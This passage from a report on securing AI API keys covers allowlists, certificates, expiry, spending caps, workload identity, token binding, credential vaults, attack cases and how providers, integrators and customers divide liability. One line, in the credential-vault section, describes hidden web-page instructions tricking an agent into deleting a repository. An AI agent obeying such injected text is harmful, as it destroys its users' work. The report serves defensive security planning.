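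An allowlist would stop a reseller like Jet Night from using the key, because the reseller's gateway sends requests from its own servers. It wouldn't stop an intruder who sends requests from the chatbot's server. Hosting platforms often send many customers' requests from the same addresses, so another customer who had the key might be able to use it from there. The main ongoing work is keeping the list correct. If the chatbot moves to a backup server with an unlisted address, it stops working, and a correction at OpenAI can take 15 minutes to apply.

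Tamarack could also take the stricter step of requiring a client certificate, a file that identifies a program and comes with a private key. The program uses the private key to prove that the certificate belongs to it, without sending the key. Once a customer activates the check described in OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*, each request needs an accepted certificate as well as the usual API key, so an API key copied from a log is useless on its own. A customer who uploads the certificate of its signing authority but doesn't activate the check gets no extra protection. xAI, the maker of Grok, offers the same kind of check.

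Certificates take more work than a list of addresses. Tamarack has to issue one to each program and replace it before it expires. OpenAI doesn't check authorities' lists of revoked certificates, so if a thief copies one program's private key, Tamarack has to tighten its filter or stop trusting the authority that signed the certificate, which may cut off other programs. A thief who can read every file on the server may also take the private key along with the API key, unless the private key is stored on a chip that prevents copying.

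### An end date and a spending limit

A thief can use a long-lived key years after it leaks. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) mentions an intruder who got into a company in late 2025 with AWS keys that had probably leaked in a 2022 incident at a password-management provider.

Anthropic lets the creator of a key choose a lifetime from three hours to 30 days, a custom period or no end date. An organization can set a maximum, which rules out keys with no end date. Anthropic also suggests replacing keys on a regular schedule, for example every 90 days. On that schedule, if theft is equally likely on any day, a stolen key has 45 days left on average, which is more than enough for a reseller. But a 90-day limit would have helped LiteLLM, whose exposed master key still worked after four and a half months.

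An expired key stops the chatbot just as a revoked one does. Anthropic emails the key's creator a week before the key expires, which doesn't help if the creator has left, and sends no warning for keys that last less than seven days. Turning on an expiration limit may not affect the oldest and riskiest keys. For example, Mistral AI's *API key expiration policy* applies only to new keys.

A hard spending cap limits the loss, as the Jet Night figures showed, but Anthropic's workspace caps are monthly, so a thief who gets the key on the second could spend most of the month's allowance overnight. A limit on tokens per minute slows the spending. If Tamarack allows 100,000 input tokens a minute at $5 per million, a thief can spend at most $720 a day on input. A customer that pays in advance can also turn off automatic top-ups, or keep them small, so a thief can't spend much more than the remaining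 credit.

According to Mistral AI's *Manage Workspace usage and limits*, a workspace that reaches its limit loses access until the next month or until an administrator raises the limit. An administrator therefore has to be reachable on a busy weekend to restore access.

### One identity per purpose, and a rehearsed revocation

If each program has its own key, as with a gateway's virtual keys, logging can shorten the misuse of a stolen key, though it can't prevent the theft. Anthropic's newer keys belong either to a person or to a service account. A personal key stops working when its owner leaves the organization, so a shared program should use a service account's key. The older workspace keys keep working after their creator leaves.

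Separate keys mean more keys to track, and usage records can be incomplete. Google notes that requests made with its auth keys don't appear in its usage figures for service accounts, so an administrator who checks only those figures would miss them.

Providers disagree about what to do first after a leak. Anthropic advises customers to revoke the key immediately. In Google's checklist, customers create a new key, update the application, and disable the old key only after the new one works. Google's order keeps the application running, but the thief can keep using the old key in the meantime. At Jet Night's rate, a 20-minute update would cost about $42,000. Anthropic's order is usually better for a chatbot, but it might not be for a program that a hospital relies on.

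A company that practises replacing its keys can often avoid the choice. Anthropic lets an administrator disable a key and re-enable it later, whereas deleting a key can't be undone. Suppose Tamarack installs a second key at a quiet time and then disables the first. The chatbot keeps working, but the nightly tests fail because everyone had forgotten that the build system also had a copy of the old key. Tamarack re-enables that key, fixes the tests and tries again a week later. It now knows where its copies are and how long a replacement takes. Without the exercise, it would have discovered the forgotten copy during a real theft, when something broke. The exercise takes a few hours of staff time.

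### How a program can do without a lasting key

With all these settings, Tamarack still has to store and replace a secret string. Workload identity removes that string. A workload, which is a running program such as a chatbot or a test, proves what it is to an identity service, and the provider gives it a short-lived credential in return.

Suppose Tamarack's build system runs on GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software on GitHub's machines. An administrator first sets up three things, which Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes. She registers GitHub as an issuer, meaning a service whose signed statements Anthropic should accept for Tamarack. She creates a service account for the tests. And she writes a rule about which GitHub jobs may act as that service account. After that, each test job gets its credential as follows:

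1. GitHub starts the job and knows which repository and branch it came from. The job asks GitHub for an identity token, which is a signed statement of those facts.
2. The job sends the identity token to Anthropic and names the rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against the public keys that GitHub publishes. It then checks the facts in the token against the rule and, by default, refuses an identity token that someone has already exchanged.
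4. Anthropic returns an access token for the service account, and the job uses it in place of an API key.
5. If the job is still running when the access token is about to expire, it repeats the exchange with a new identity token.

The job doesn't need to be given a password in advance, because GitHub started it and can confirm its identity. The job receives a temporary credential for requesting identity tokens, but that credential works only while the job runs.

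Anthropic's access tokens last between one minute and 24 hours, and the guided setup suggests ten minutes. An access token also can't last longer than twice the time left on the identity token, unless that would be less than the one-minute minimum. Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions* says a GitHub identity token lasts about five minutes, so an access token for Tamarack's tests would last about ten minutes at most and would have expired if a thief found it in a log the next day. In the October thefts that Wiz followed, somebody tested two stolen keys within 30 minutes, which would have been too late for a ten-minute token but in time for a one-hour token.

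Anthropic made workload identity federation generally available in June 2026 and records every exchange under the service account, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a feature that works in much the same way. It accepts identities from AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, GitHub and others, and each rule can give the token fewer permissions than the service account has.

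The cloud companies use their own identity systems. A program with an AWS identity can generate short-term keys for Bedrock and for Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service. The Claude Platform keys last 12 hours by default and, according to AWS, work only for identities with permission to use them. Google Cloud's *Workload Identity Federation with X.509 certificates* lets programs exchange a client certificate for short-lived Google Cloud credentials. Microsoft lets programs call the models it hosts on Azure with tokens from Entra ID, its identity service, instead of keys.

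Most of the work is in the setup, and a program on an office computer may have no platform to confirm its identity. Old keys can also undo the benefit without anyone noticing. If the variable that held the API key is still set, Anthropic's software uses that key and ignores the new arrangement. The tests pass and the administrator thinks she has finished, but the long-lived key is still in use. Anthropic therefore tells customers to remove the variable everywhere, check which credential the program is using, and then delete the key.

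The same method also works when a supplier needs access to a customer's systems. According to Anthropic's *Federated cloud access*, Claude Tag, a product in public beta, proves its identity to customers' systems with a short-lived signed token, so customers don't have to store a credential in Claude. With an arrangement like this, Cursor wouldn't have needed to give Fireworks a lasting key to its storage. An intruder inside Fireworks might still have been able to request tokens, but only while they had access.

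### Tokens that fail when copied

A short-lived token is usually still a bearer token, so anyone with a copy can use it until it expires. Two internet standards prevent this by tying the token to a private key that the caller never sends.

RFC 8705 ties a token to the caller's client certificate. When the server issues the token, it puts a fingerprint of the certificate in it. On each later request, the API checks that the certificate on the connection has the same fingerprint. A thief can copy the token and even the certificate, which isn't secret, but can't complete the connection without the private key.

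RFC 9449, known as DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession), does the same without certificates. The program creates a public and a private key, and the server ties the token to the public key. With every request, the program sends a note signed with the private key, containing the type of request, its address, the time and a single-use identifier. The API checks the signature with the public key. A thief who copies both the token and a note from a log can use them only for the same type of request to the same address, and only for a short time. A server that records the identifiers can also reject a note that has already been used.

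OpenAI's certificate check is close to the two standards but doesn't follow either. OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates* describes how a program exchanges its certificate for a token that lasts up to an hour, then presents both the token and a certificate with each request. An outsider with only the token can't make requests. But the token isn't tied to the original certificate, so someone who controls another of Tamarack's programs could combine the chatbot's token with that program's certificate, if Tamarack's settings accept both. Anthropic's documentation describes its access tokens as ordinary bearer tokens.

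| What the program uses | A thief copies it from a log | A thief runs code inside the program |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting API key | Works until it expires or someone revokes it | Can copy the key and use it elsewhere |
| A short-lived bearer token | Works for minutes or hours | Can get new tokens until someone removes the thief |
| A token tied to a private key | Doesn't work | Can get and use tokens from that machine, and elsewhere if the private key is in a file |

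An address list or a certificate check would improve the first two rows. But a thief who controls the program itself can do whatever the program can do, so the limits on models and spending still matter.

### A vault that makes the call

A credential vault can keep a key out of an AI agent's stored traces, because the agent only asks for a connection by name and the vault supplies the key.

Kenney and colleagues tested their employer's vault in two experiments on 27 September 2026. They gave their test code a single connection in each, first to FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and then to GitHub. The code searched for the key where a thief would look, including 20 environment variables, 12 file locations where keys often sit, and the headers of its own request to GitHub. It also sent requests to three "echo" services, which return whatever they receive,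 to see whether the vault would attach a key to a request going to the wrong place.

All 16 checks in the paper's final count gave the result the researchers had specified beforehand. The request to GitHub succeeded although the code had no key, and no key appeared in the places searched or in the echoes. OpenAI's API, which should not have received a key, reported that none was there. The successful GitHub request matters because a broken vault that never attached a key would have passed all the searches too.

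The request to FRED failed because the vault was set to put the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues report this, but they scored whether a connection works separately from whether it leaks, so the failure doesn't lower the 16 out of 16. The failure does make the first experiment weaker evidence, because the experiment doesn't show that the vault was handling a working key.

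Sixteen checks of a company's own product by its own staff can show that the design works in a simple case, but not how often it fails. Kenney and colleagues didn't test whether a website could capture the key by redirecting the request, or how the vault encrypts what it stores. They also scored eight threats with and without the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. With the vault, the score for pasting a secret into a chat fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, though the reason for the small drop is sound. If hidden instructions on a web page trick the agent into deleting a repository, the vault will add the key to that request too, provided the key allows it.

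A vault makes the most sense for services that accept only long-lived keys. Tamarack would have to run the vault or pay someone else to, and the vault would hold many keys in one place, as LiteLLM's gateway does.

### When the thief controls the issuer

The main objection to short-lived credentials is that they only move the trust to an identity service. If Anthropic relies on GitHub to identify Tamarack's jobs, anyone who can start the right job at GitHub gets access to Claude. Anthropic concedes that the arrangement is only as strong as the identity service, and warns that a long-lived secret used one step earlier can undermine it.

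This happened to a company in Google Cloud's report. The company's build system on GitHub could get temporary AWS credentials through the kind of identity link described above. In August 2025, attackers tampered with Nx, a popular programming tool. An employee's code editor installed the compromised version, and malware stole the employee's long-lived GitHub token.

Two days later, a group that Google tracks as UNC6426 was searching the company's GitHub account with a tool that runs malicious build jobs to extract secrets. The group found a service account's credentials and used them to request AWS credentials through the identity link. AWS issued them because the request appeared to come from the company's build system. The AWS credentials were for a role that could create other roles, so the attackers used it to create an administrator role. They went from one stolen token to full control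 of the company's AWS account in under 72 hours. They read stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's private code public.

A narrower trust rule could have stopped them at the identity link. A rule that accepts any job from the company's GitHub account will also accept one that an attacker just wrote. Anthropic's guide for GitHub recommends naming a single repository and its protected main branch, so that a job on a new branch gets no token. For sensitive jobs, the rule can also require a GitHub "environment" in which jobs run only after a reviewer approves them. An attacker then needs both a way to change the protected code and a reviewer's approval. This makes an attack harder but not impossible, since LiteLLM's attacker in October had tokens for two engineers.

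Google Cloud blames the role's permissions and doesn't say how narrow the trust conditions were. It recommends that a build system that only updates existing servers not be able to create new roles, and that a second person approve such changes. For access to models, this means giving the build system a token that can only call models, never one that can manage the whole Anthropic or OpenAI organization. Attackers who took over the identity link could then run up a bill but couldn't add accounts or raise the spending limit.

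I think the objection is correct but doesn't favour lasting keys.

A company that builds its software on GitHub usually stores its keys there. The attackers' tool was made to extract such secrets, so it might well have found a long-lived AWS key. That key would have kept working after the company removed the attackers from GitHub.

### What only the provider can do

A customer can't search the whole internet for its keys and may not know that one has leaked, but the provider knows what its keys look like and can turn one off without asking anybody. In August 2024, GitHub (2024) announced that it would search public code for Anthropic's keys and forward any it found to Anthropic, which automatically deactivates them and emails the owner.

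This works well for the most common mistake, but it covers only public code on GitHub. Private code gets the same search only if the customer pays for GitHub's security product. The partnership wouldn't find a key in a web page's JavaScript, a support ticket or a gateway's stolen database. A thief can also hide a key from a search. The malware in Google Cloud's case uploaded the employee's token to a public GitHub repository, where a scanner could have caught it only if the token was in a form the scanner recognized.

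To catch leaks that no search can find, the provider has to look for unusual use, such as requests from a new country or to a model not previously called with that key. Customers also do these things for good reasons, such as trying a new model the day it comes out, so a provider that cuts off every account with unusual activity will stop some thefts but also block some honest businesses.

Customers can find it hard to tell why a provider has cut them off. In May 2026, a customer wrote in *All API keys from our domain return 403 PERMISSION_DENIED* that every Gemini request from the company's domain was failing with a message to contact support. The customer had ruled out several of its own settings and had seen other people report the same error that week. The cause is unknown and may not have been a mistaken response to suspected theft. Either way, a company whose product depends on the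 model loses access to it, and new keys don't help if the provider has blocked the whole account.

A provider should act faster when the evidence that a key has leaked is stronger. A key in public code is available to anyone, so the provider should revoke it at once, even if that stops the owner's application. Unusual traffic is weaker evidence, so a provider could first limit the key's request rate and call the customer, provided the customer can be reached. Google Cloud disables exposed service account keys by default but lets customers choose a different response in advance. This seems sensible, because customers who have never considered the question get the safer setting, and those who can't tolerate a sudden stop can plan for it.

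## How providers, integrators and customers divide responsibility

A customer that gives a key full permissions and no expiry date is taking a financial risk, because Anthropic and OpenAI both hold customers responsible for whatever happens on their accounts. It usually isn't breaking its contract with the provider, though. The providers' terms are less clear about who should notice that a key has been stolen and who should find out what the thief read.

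### What the customer agrees to

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account and for the fees the account incurs. Neither clause makes an exception for requests made by a thief. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* also makes the customer responsible for all activity, and it makes fees non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise. The version dated 1 January 2026 keeps the refund rule. A customer has 30 days from the date of an invoice to dispute it, but nothing in the agreement guarantees that theft is sufficient grounds, so a refund depends largely on the provider's goodwill.

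Customers also have to report breaches of their accounts promptly, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a deadline in hours. Anthropic expects notice once the customer believes that someone has compromised its account, and OpenAI expects it once the customer becomes aware of unauthorized access.

OpenAI also forbids customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys "from, to, or with a third party". The clause is presumably meant for resellers like Jet Night, but it has no exception for suppliers. Its literal wording could cover a company that stores its key with Braintrust or Railway, or a developer who sends one to a contractor. OpenAI seems unlikely to pursue such ordinary uses, but a customer that breaches this part of the agreement loses its protection against claims for indirect losses. A cautious customer might therefore ask OpenAI to confirm in writing that it can store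 its key with a supplier.

### What the provider promises in return

Providers mainly promise to protect their own systems. OpenAI promises to limit staff access to people who need it, test its services for weaknesses at least once a year and assess its suppliers. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) lists similar measures, including a second login factor for every system that processes customer data. Both companies monitor their systems, but neither promises in these documents to tell customers if a stranger seems to be using their key.

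In practice, providers do more than their agreements require. OpenAI disables a key at once if it finds it on the public internet or inside an app in an app store. But this commitment appears in a help article rather than in the agreement, so a customer would probably struggle to claim compensation for a key that OpenAI missed.

Providers make limited promises about breaches. Anthropic will notify a customer within 48 hours of learning of a breach of its own security that affects the customer's personal data. If a thief uses a customer's valid key to read the customer's files, Anthropic's security has arguably worked as intended, so the 48-hour promise probably doesn't apply. OpenAI (2025) uses a broader definition in its addendum, which covers any breach of security that exposes personal data held by OpenAI or its suppliers for the customer. This definition applies regardless of whose security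 failed, so it might cover a stolen key. But OpenAI promises notice only "without undue delay".

OpenAI sets fixed deadlines for the companies that work for it to report incidents, but its standard terms don't give customers a fixed deadline for being notified. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) requires notice within 48 hours, and *Professional services security measures* (2026), which applies to subcontractors, requires it within 24.

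### When a cloud host is in between

Cloud companies describe the division of security work as "shared responsibility". Microsoft divides it according to the type of service. A company that runs its own model on rented machines has to secure the model, the application and the data. If it calls a model that Microsoft hosts, it still has to secure its own application and the way people use it. A customer using a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, has the least to do, but still has to manage how staff use the product and protect the data they put in. Microsoft, which sells these finished products, recommends starting with them because they leave the customer less to do, and that reasoning is sound.

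In all three cases, identity and access remain at least partly the customer's job. Microsoft can't know that a contractor left on Tuesday.

A host adds another contract. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers who used Claude through Google Cloud made them responsible for securing their Google accounts and promptly telling Anthropic about unauthorized access. Anthropic accepted no responsibility for Google's service. A customer with a stolen login would therefore have had to deal with both companies. Newer terms may have replaced these, but the coordination problem remains wherever one company makes the model and another runs it.

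### One leaked key, three companies

Quillback, a fictional software company, sells a claims assistant to insurers, including Tamarack Mutual. It built the assistant on a provider's model, for which it pays about $4,000 a month. Quillback keeps Tamarack's 6,000 claim letters in its own account with the provider.

On a Friday evening, a Quillback developer pastes the assistant's key into a public support forum. By Monday, a thief has downloaded the letters and resold access to the model. The buyers have run up a $180,000 bill, and one of them has used the model to write fake messages from a bank.

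Quillback owes the provider $180,000, almost four years of its normal spending. Even if it could show that the provider had ignored obvious warning signs, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms would normally limit its compensation to the fees it had paid in the previous 12 months, about $48,000. OpenAI makes an exception for gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. OpenAI's limit doesn't reduce Quillback's own debt, because it expressly excludes payment obligations. Anthropic's limit applies to damages, which probably don't include unpaid fees.

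**The fake messages** break the provider's usage policy, so the provider may suspend Quillback's account, which would also stop Tamarack's assistant. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to limit a suspension's scope and to restore access promptly once the customer fixes the problem.

If the bank then sues the provider, Quillback may have to cover the cost, which neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's terms cap. Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer has to cover outsiders' claims related to use of the services "in violation of this Agreement", and the clause doesn't specify whose use. Anthropic's clause covers violations by the customer or its users, which it defines as the customer's own customers and end users. Quillback could argue that a thief is neither a customer nor an end user. Anthropic could reply that Quillback accepted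 responsibility for all activity under its account, and an arbitrator might have to decide.

OpenAI can do business without this protection. It removed the customer's duty to cover such claims from a version of its agreement that the US government approved on 30 April 2026, because the duty conflicted with procurement rules. A small company like Quillback has no such rules to rely on.

Tamarack has no contract with the provider, and OpenAI's agreement rules out claims by third parties. Tamarack therefore has to rely on its contract with Quillback. If that contract doesn't cover stolen keys, the two companies may spend months arguing about who pays for notifying the policyholders.

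| Party | Before the leak | During the misuse | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Protect its own systems | May suspend the account | Report breaches of its own security |
| Quillback | Answer for all use of its account | Report the theft promptly | Pay the bill and tell Tamarack about the letters |
| Tamarack | Choose and check its supplier | Act on Quillback's warning | Tell policyholders where the law requires it |
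| **Nobody clearly** | Check that the key can do only what the assistant needs | Notice the unusual traffic | Find out which letters the thief read, and warn the people who got fake messages |

For each duty in the last row, one company has the necessary information and another has the reason to act. For example, the provider's records may show which files the thief opened, but Quillback has to explain the loss to Tamarack. Quillback could ask for those records, though neither provider promises them in its general terms after a theft that was the customer's fault.

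### Why a certificate doesn't answer the question

Tamarack probably asked Quillback for an audit report before signing. The usual one is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines a company's security controls. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. OpenAI requires its suppliers to have an independent audit every year, and both OpenAI and Anthropic give customers their own audit reports.

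Such a report is useful evidence that a company does the routine work. Quillback's auditor might confirm that four engineers could read the provider's key and that Quillback removed a fifth engineer's access when he left. But the auditor wouldn't normally test whether that key could also open another insurer's letters. The report also covers a past period, and a developer can create a new key with full permissions the day after that period ends.

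Zero data retention has the same limitation. It didn't protect the files that Fireworks's customers had shared for other purposes, and it doesn't change what a key can do.

A provider's promises can also end when data moves to another company. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI isn't responsible for data once ChatGPT has passed it to an outside company's app at the user's request. The terms make the app's developer responsible for the security of its own API and of the requests it receives, so an audit of OpenAI would reveal little about that developer.

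To learn what Quillback can reach, Tamarack would need a list of every credential Quillback holds, with what each one gives access to, who can use it and when it expires. Tamarack should also ask who can revoke each one outside business hours. Quillback may not have such a list, and Tamarack should find that out before handing over 6,000 letters. Anthropic lets customers inspect its relevant controls at their own expense, but few companies of Tamarack's size would pay for that, and the inspection wouldn't cover Quillback.

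### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Zero retention can also make a stolen key harder to detect. A system that checks each request and then discards it may miss misuse spread over several requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic argued that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread across many sessions and accounts, so monitoring needs records that go back some time. When it released Claude Fable 5, it began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days. Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found that hard to accept.

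On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A customer can keep the records in its own storage at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen or leaked credentials, and send any warnings directly to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

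Zero retention here means that Anthropic itself keeps nothing, but The Stack noted that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that OpenAI had in August announced a system with a similar purpose, which monitors use without retaining customers' prompts and answers.

Anthropic's arrangement assigns part of a duty that nobody clearly held in the Quillback case. Anthropic looks for unusual traffic, and the customer decides what to do about it. That makes sense because the customer can tell whether the traffic comes from a thief or a new product launch. But the customer also has to staff the queue of alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A bank has people on duty all night, but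 at Quillback a warning sent on Friday night might wait until Monday. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement that it would disable the key in the meantime.

The stored records also need protection. They may contain secrets and personal data, as Cursor's traces did, and an intruder who controls the customer's cloud account might be able to read or delete them. Regulated companies probably protect such storage better than most, so the arrangement suits them better than it would suit a start-up.

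Anthropic planned to introduce the safeguards in phases and make them broadly available later in the autumn. It doesn't charge for them, though customers pay their cloud company for storage. Anthropic was also working on support for other companies' products built on Claude. Even with that support, a warning might go only to Quillback, unless its contract with Tamarack required it to pass the warning on.

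### Conditions for contractors and partners

Providers can set stricter conditions for outsiders who work on their systems or use restricted models, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing and OpenAI for Daybreak. OpenAI's rules for subcontractors are a much more detailed example, though they apply to companies that provide professional services to OpenAI or on its behalf, not to every partner with a restricted model.

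A subcontractor must give OpenAI a list of everyone who will do the work at least 15 days before it starts, and must update it within 24 hours of any change. Only people on the list may have access, and only while they need it. They may use models and credentials only for the agreed work, and they can't do similar work for another AI lab at the same time without permission. The subcontractor may not involve another company without OpenAI's written approval. When someone with access managed by OpenAI leaves, the subcontractor must tell OpenAI within two hours.

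These rules address much of what reportedly went wrong with Mythos Preview, but contract rules can't block requests on their own. The contractor in that case may well have broken a similar rule, since few companies allow staff to share their logins with a chat group. The list of names is much more useful if the provider's entitlement check uses it.

A subcontractor may not tell customers about an incident unless OpenAI directs it to or the law requires it. This rule prevents several companies from giving conflicting accounts, but affected customers have to wait for OpenAI even when the subcontractor already knows enough to warn them.

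### What the law adds

Contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and the stronger company usually writes the terms. The law could cover what contracts leave out, but the newest AI rules deal mostly with model weights. Older rules on finance and personal data deal better with third parties.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The European Commission has the power to fine these providers from 2 August 2026. Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its security commitment mentions unauthorized access as well as theft of the model, so it could apply to an incident like the one with Mythos Preview. However, most of its detailed measures protect weights,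 and it exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is narrower. It requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to report certain critical incidents to the state. Unauthorized access to weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury, so the definition does not cover a stranger who uses a restricted model to build websites.

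DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, has applied since 17 January 2025 and takes almost the opposite approach. It covers the technology services that banks, insurers and other financial companies buy, whether or not they involve AI. If Tamarack were a European insurer, it would have to keep a register of its technology contracts and include certain security terms in them. For important functions, it would also need the right to inspect Quillback and rules for Quillback's own suppliers. Tamarack would remain fully responsible to its regulator, even for problems Quillback caused.

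Every US state has a law on notifying people whose personal data has been exposed. A company that holds data for another generally has to tell the data's owner, which then tells the people affected. These laws usually apply only to certain kinds of data, such as a name together with a driver's licence number. Tamarack's letters would probably include some such data, but the theft of a key alone usually wouldn't trigger these laws, however large the resulting bill.

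| Rule | Covers weights? | Covers access through third parties? | Main deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, in detail | Partly | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| SB 53 | Yes | Only if it leads to one of the listed incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| DORA | Not specifically | Yes, for financial companies | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, normally within 24 hours of discovering it |
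| US state breach laws | No | Yes, if it exposes certain personal data | Varies; 30 days in California |

None of these rules settles who pays for a thief's use of a model.

### Who should bear the loss

One argument for making providers pay for the use of stolen keys is that they can see thousands of accounts and recognize a reseller that moves from one stolen key to the next, whereas a customer sees only its own account. Providers also choose the default settings, and one change by OpenAI to the permissions of new keys would protect more companies than advice would. Providers can currently charge customers for stolen use, so they have less reason to prevent it than if they bore the loss.

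US law limits what a consumer owes for unauthorized credit card charges to $50, which gives card companies a strong reason to detect fraud. Anthropic compares an API key to a credit card number, but API customers don't have the same limit on charges from a stolen key.

This argument is weaker when the provider can't see the traffic, as with Claude on Bedrock, where AWS would have to do the detecting. Even complete records might not show whether Quillback's $180,000 of usage in one weekend came from a theft or a successful launch.

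Customers know things that providers can't find out. Only Quillback knows which developers need the key, what the assistant is for and whether a contractor was given a copy of the key. If the provider paid for every theft, Quillback would have less reason to keep track of these things. A dishonest customer could also run an expensive job and then report its key stolen. The provider would find that hard to disprove because the requests would look the same as a thief's. The provider would pass the cost on to every customer, including the careful ones.

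These are good reasons not to copy the $50 rule, especially as most API customers are businesses, but they don't justify charging Quillback for almost four years' worth of use in one weekend. The US rules for consumers' debit cards divide the loss more evenly. Someone who reports a lost card within two business days of noticing owes at most $50, and someone who waits longer can owe $500 or more. This gives customers a reason to report quickly and banks a reason to look for fraud.

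A spending cap could divide responsibility for API keys in a similar way. The provider could give each account a hard monthly cap of three times its usual bill and let the customer raise it. Quillback would then lose at most $12,000. If Quillback had raised the cap to $200,000 for a launch and forgotten to lower it, it would owe the full $180,000, which seems fair because it chose the risk. If the provider failed to enforce the cap, the provider would pay any charges above it. The provider wouldn't have to guess whether the traffic was genuine, and a dishonest customer would gain little by inventing a theft.

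The cap wouldn't have protected the letters, because downloading 6,000 of them costs almost nothing, and a refund can't undo the disclosure of a policyholder's medical history to a stranger. For stored data, the provider should create keys without permission to open files, and the customer should be responsible for any key to which it adds that permission.
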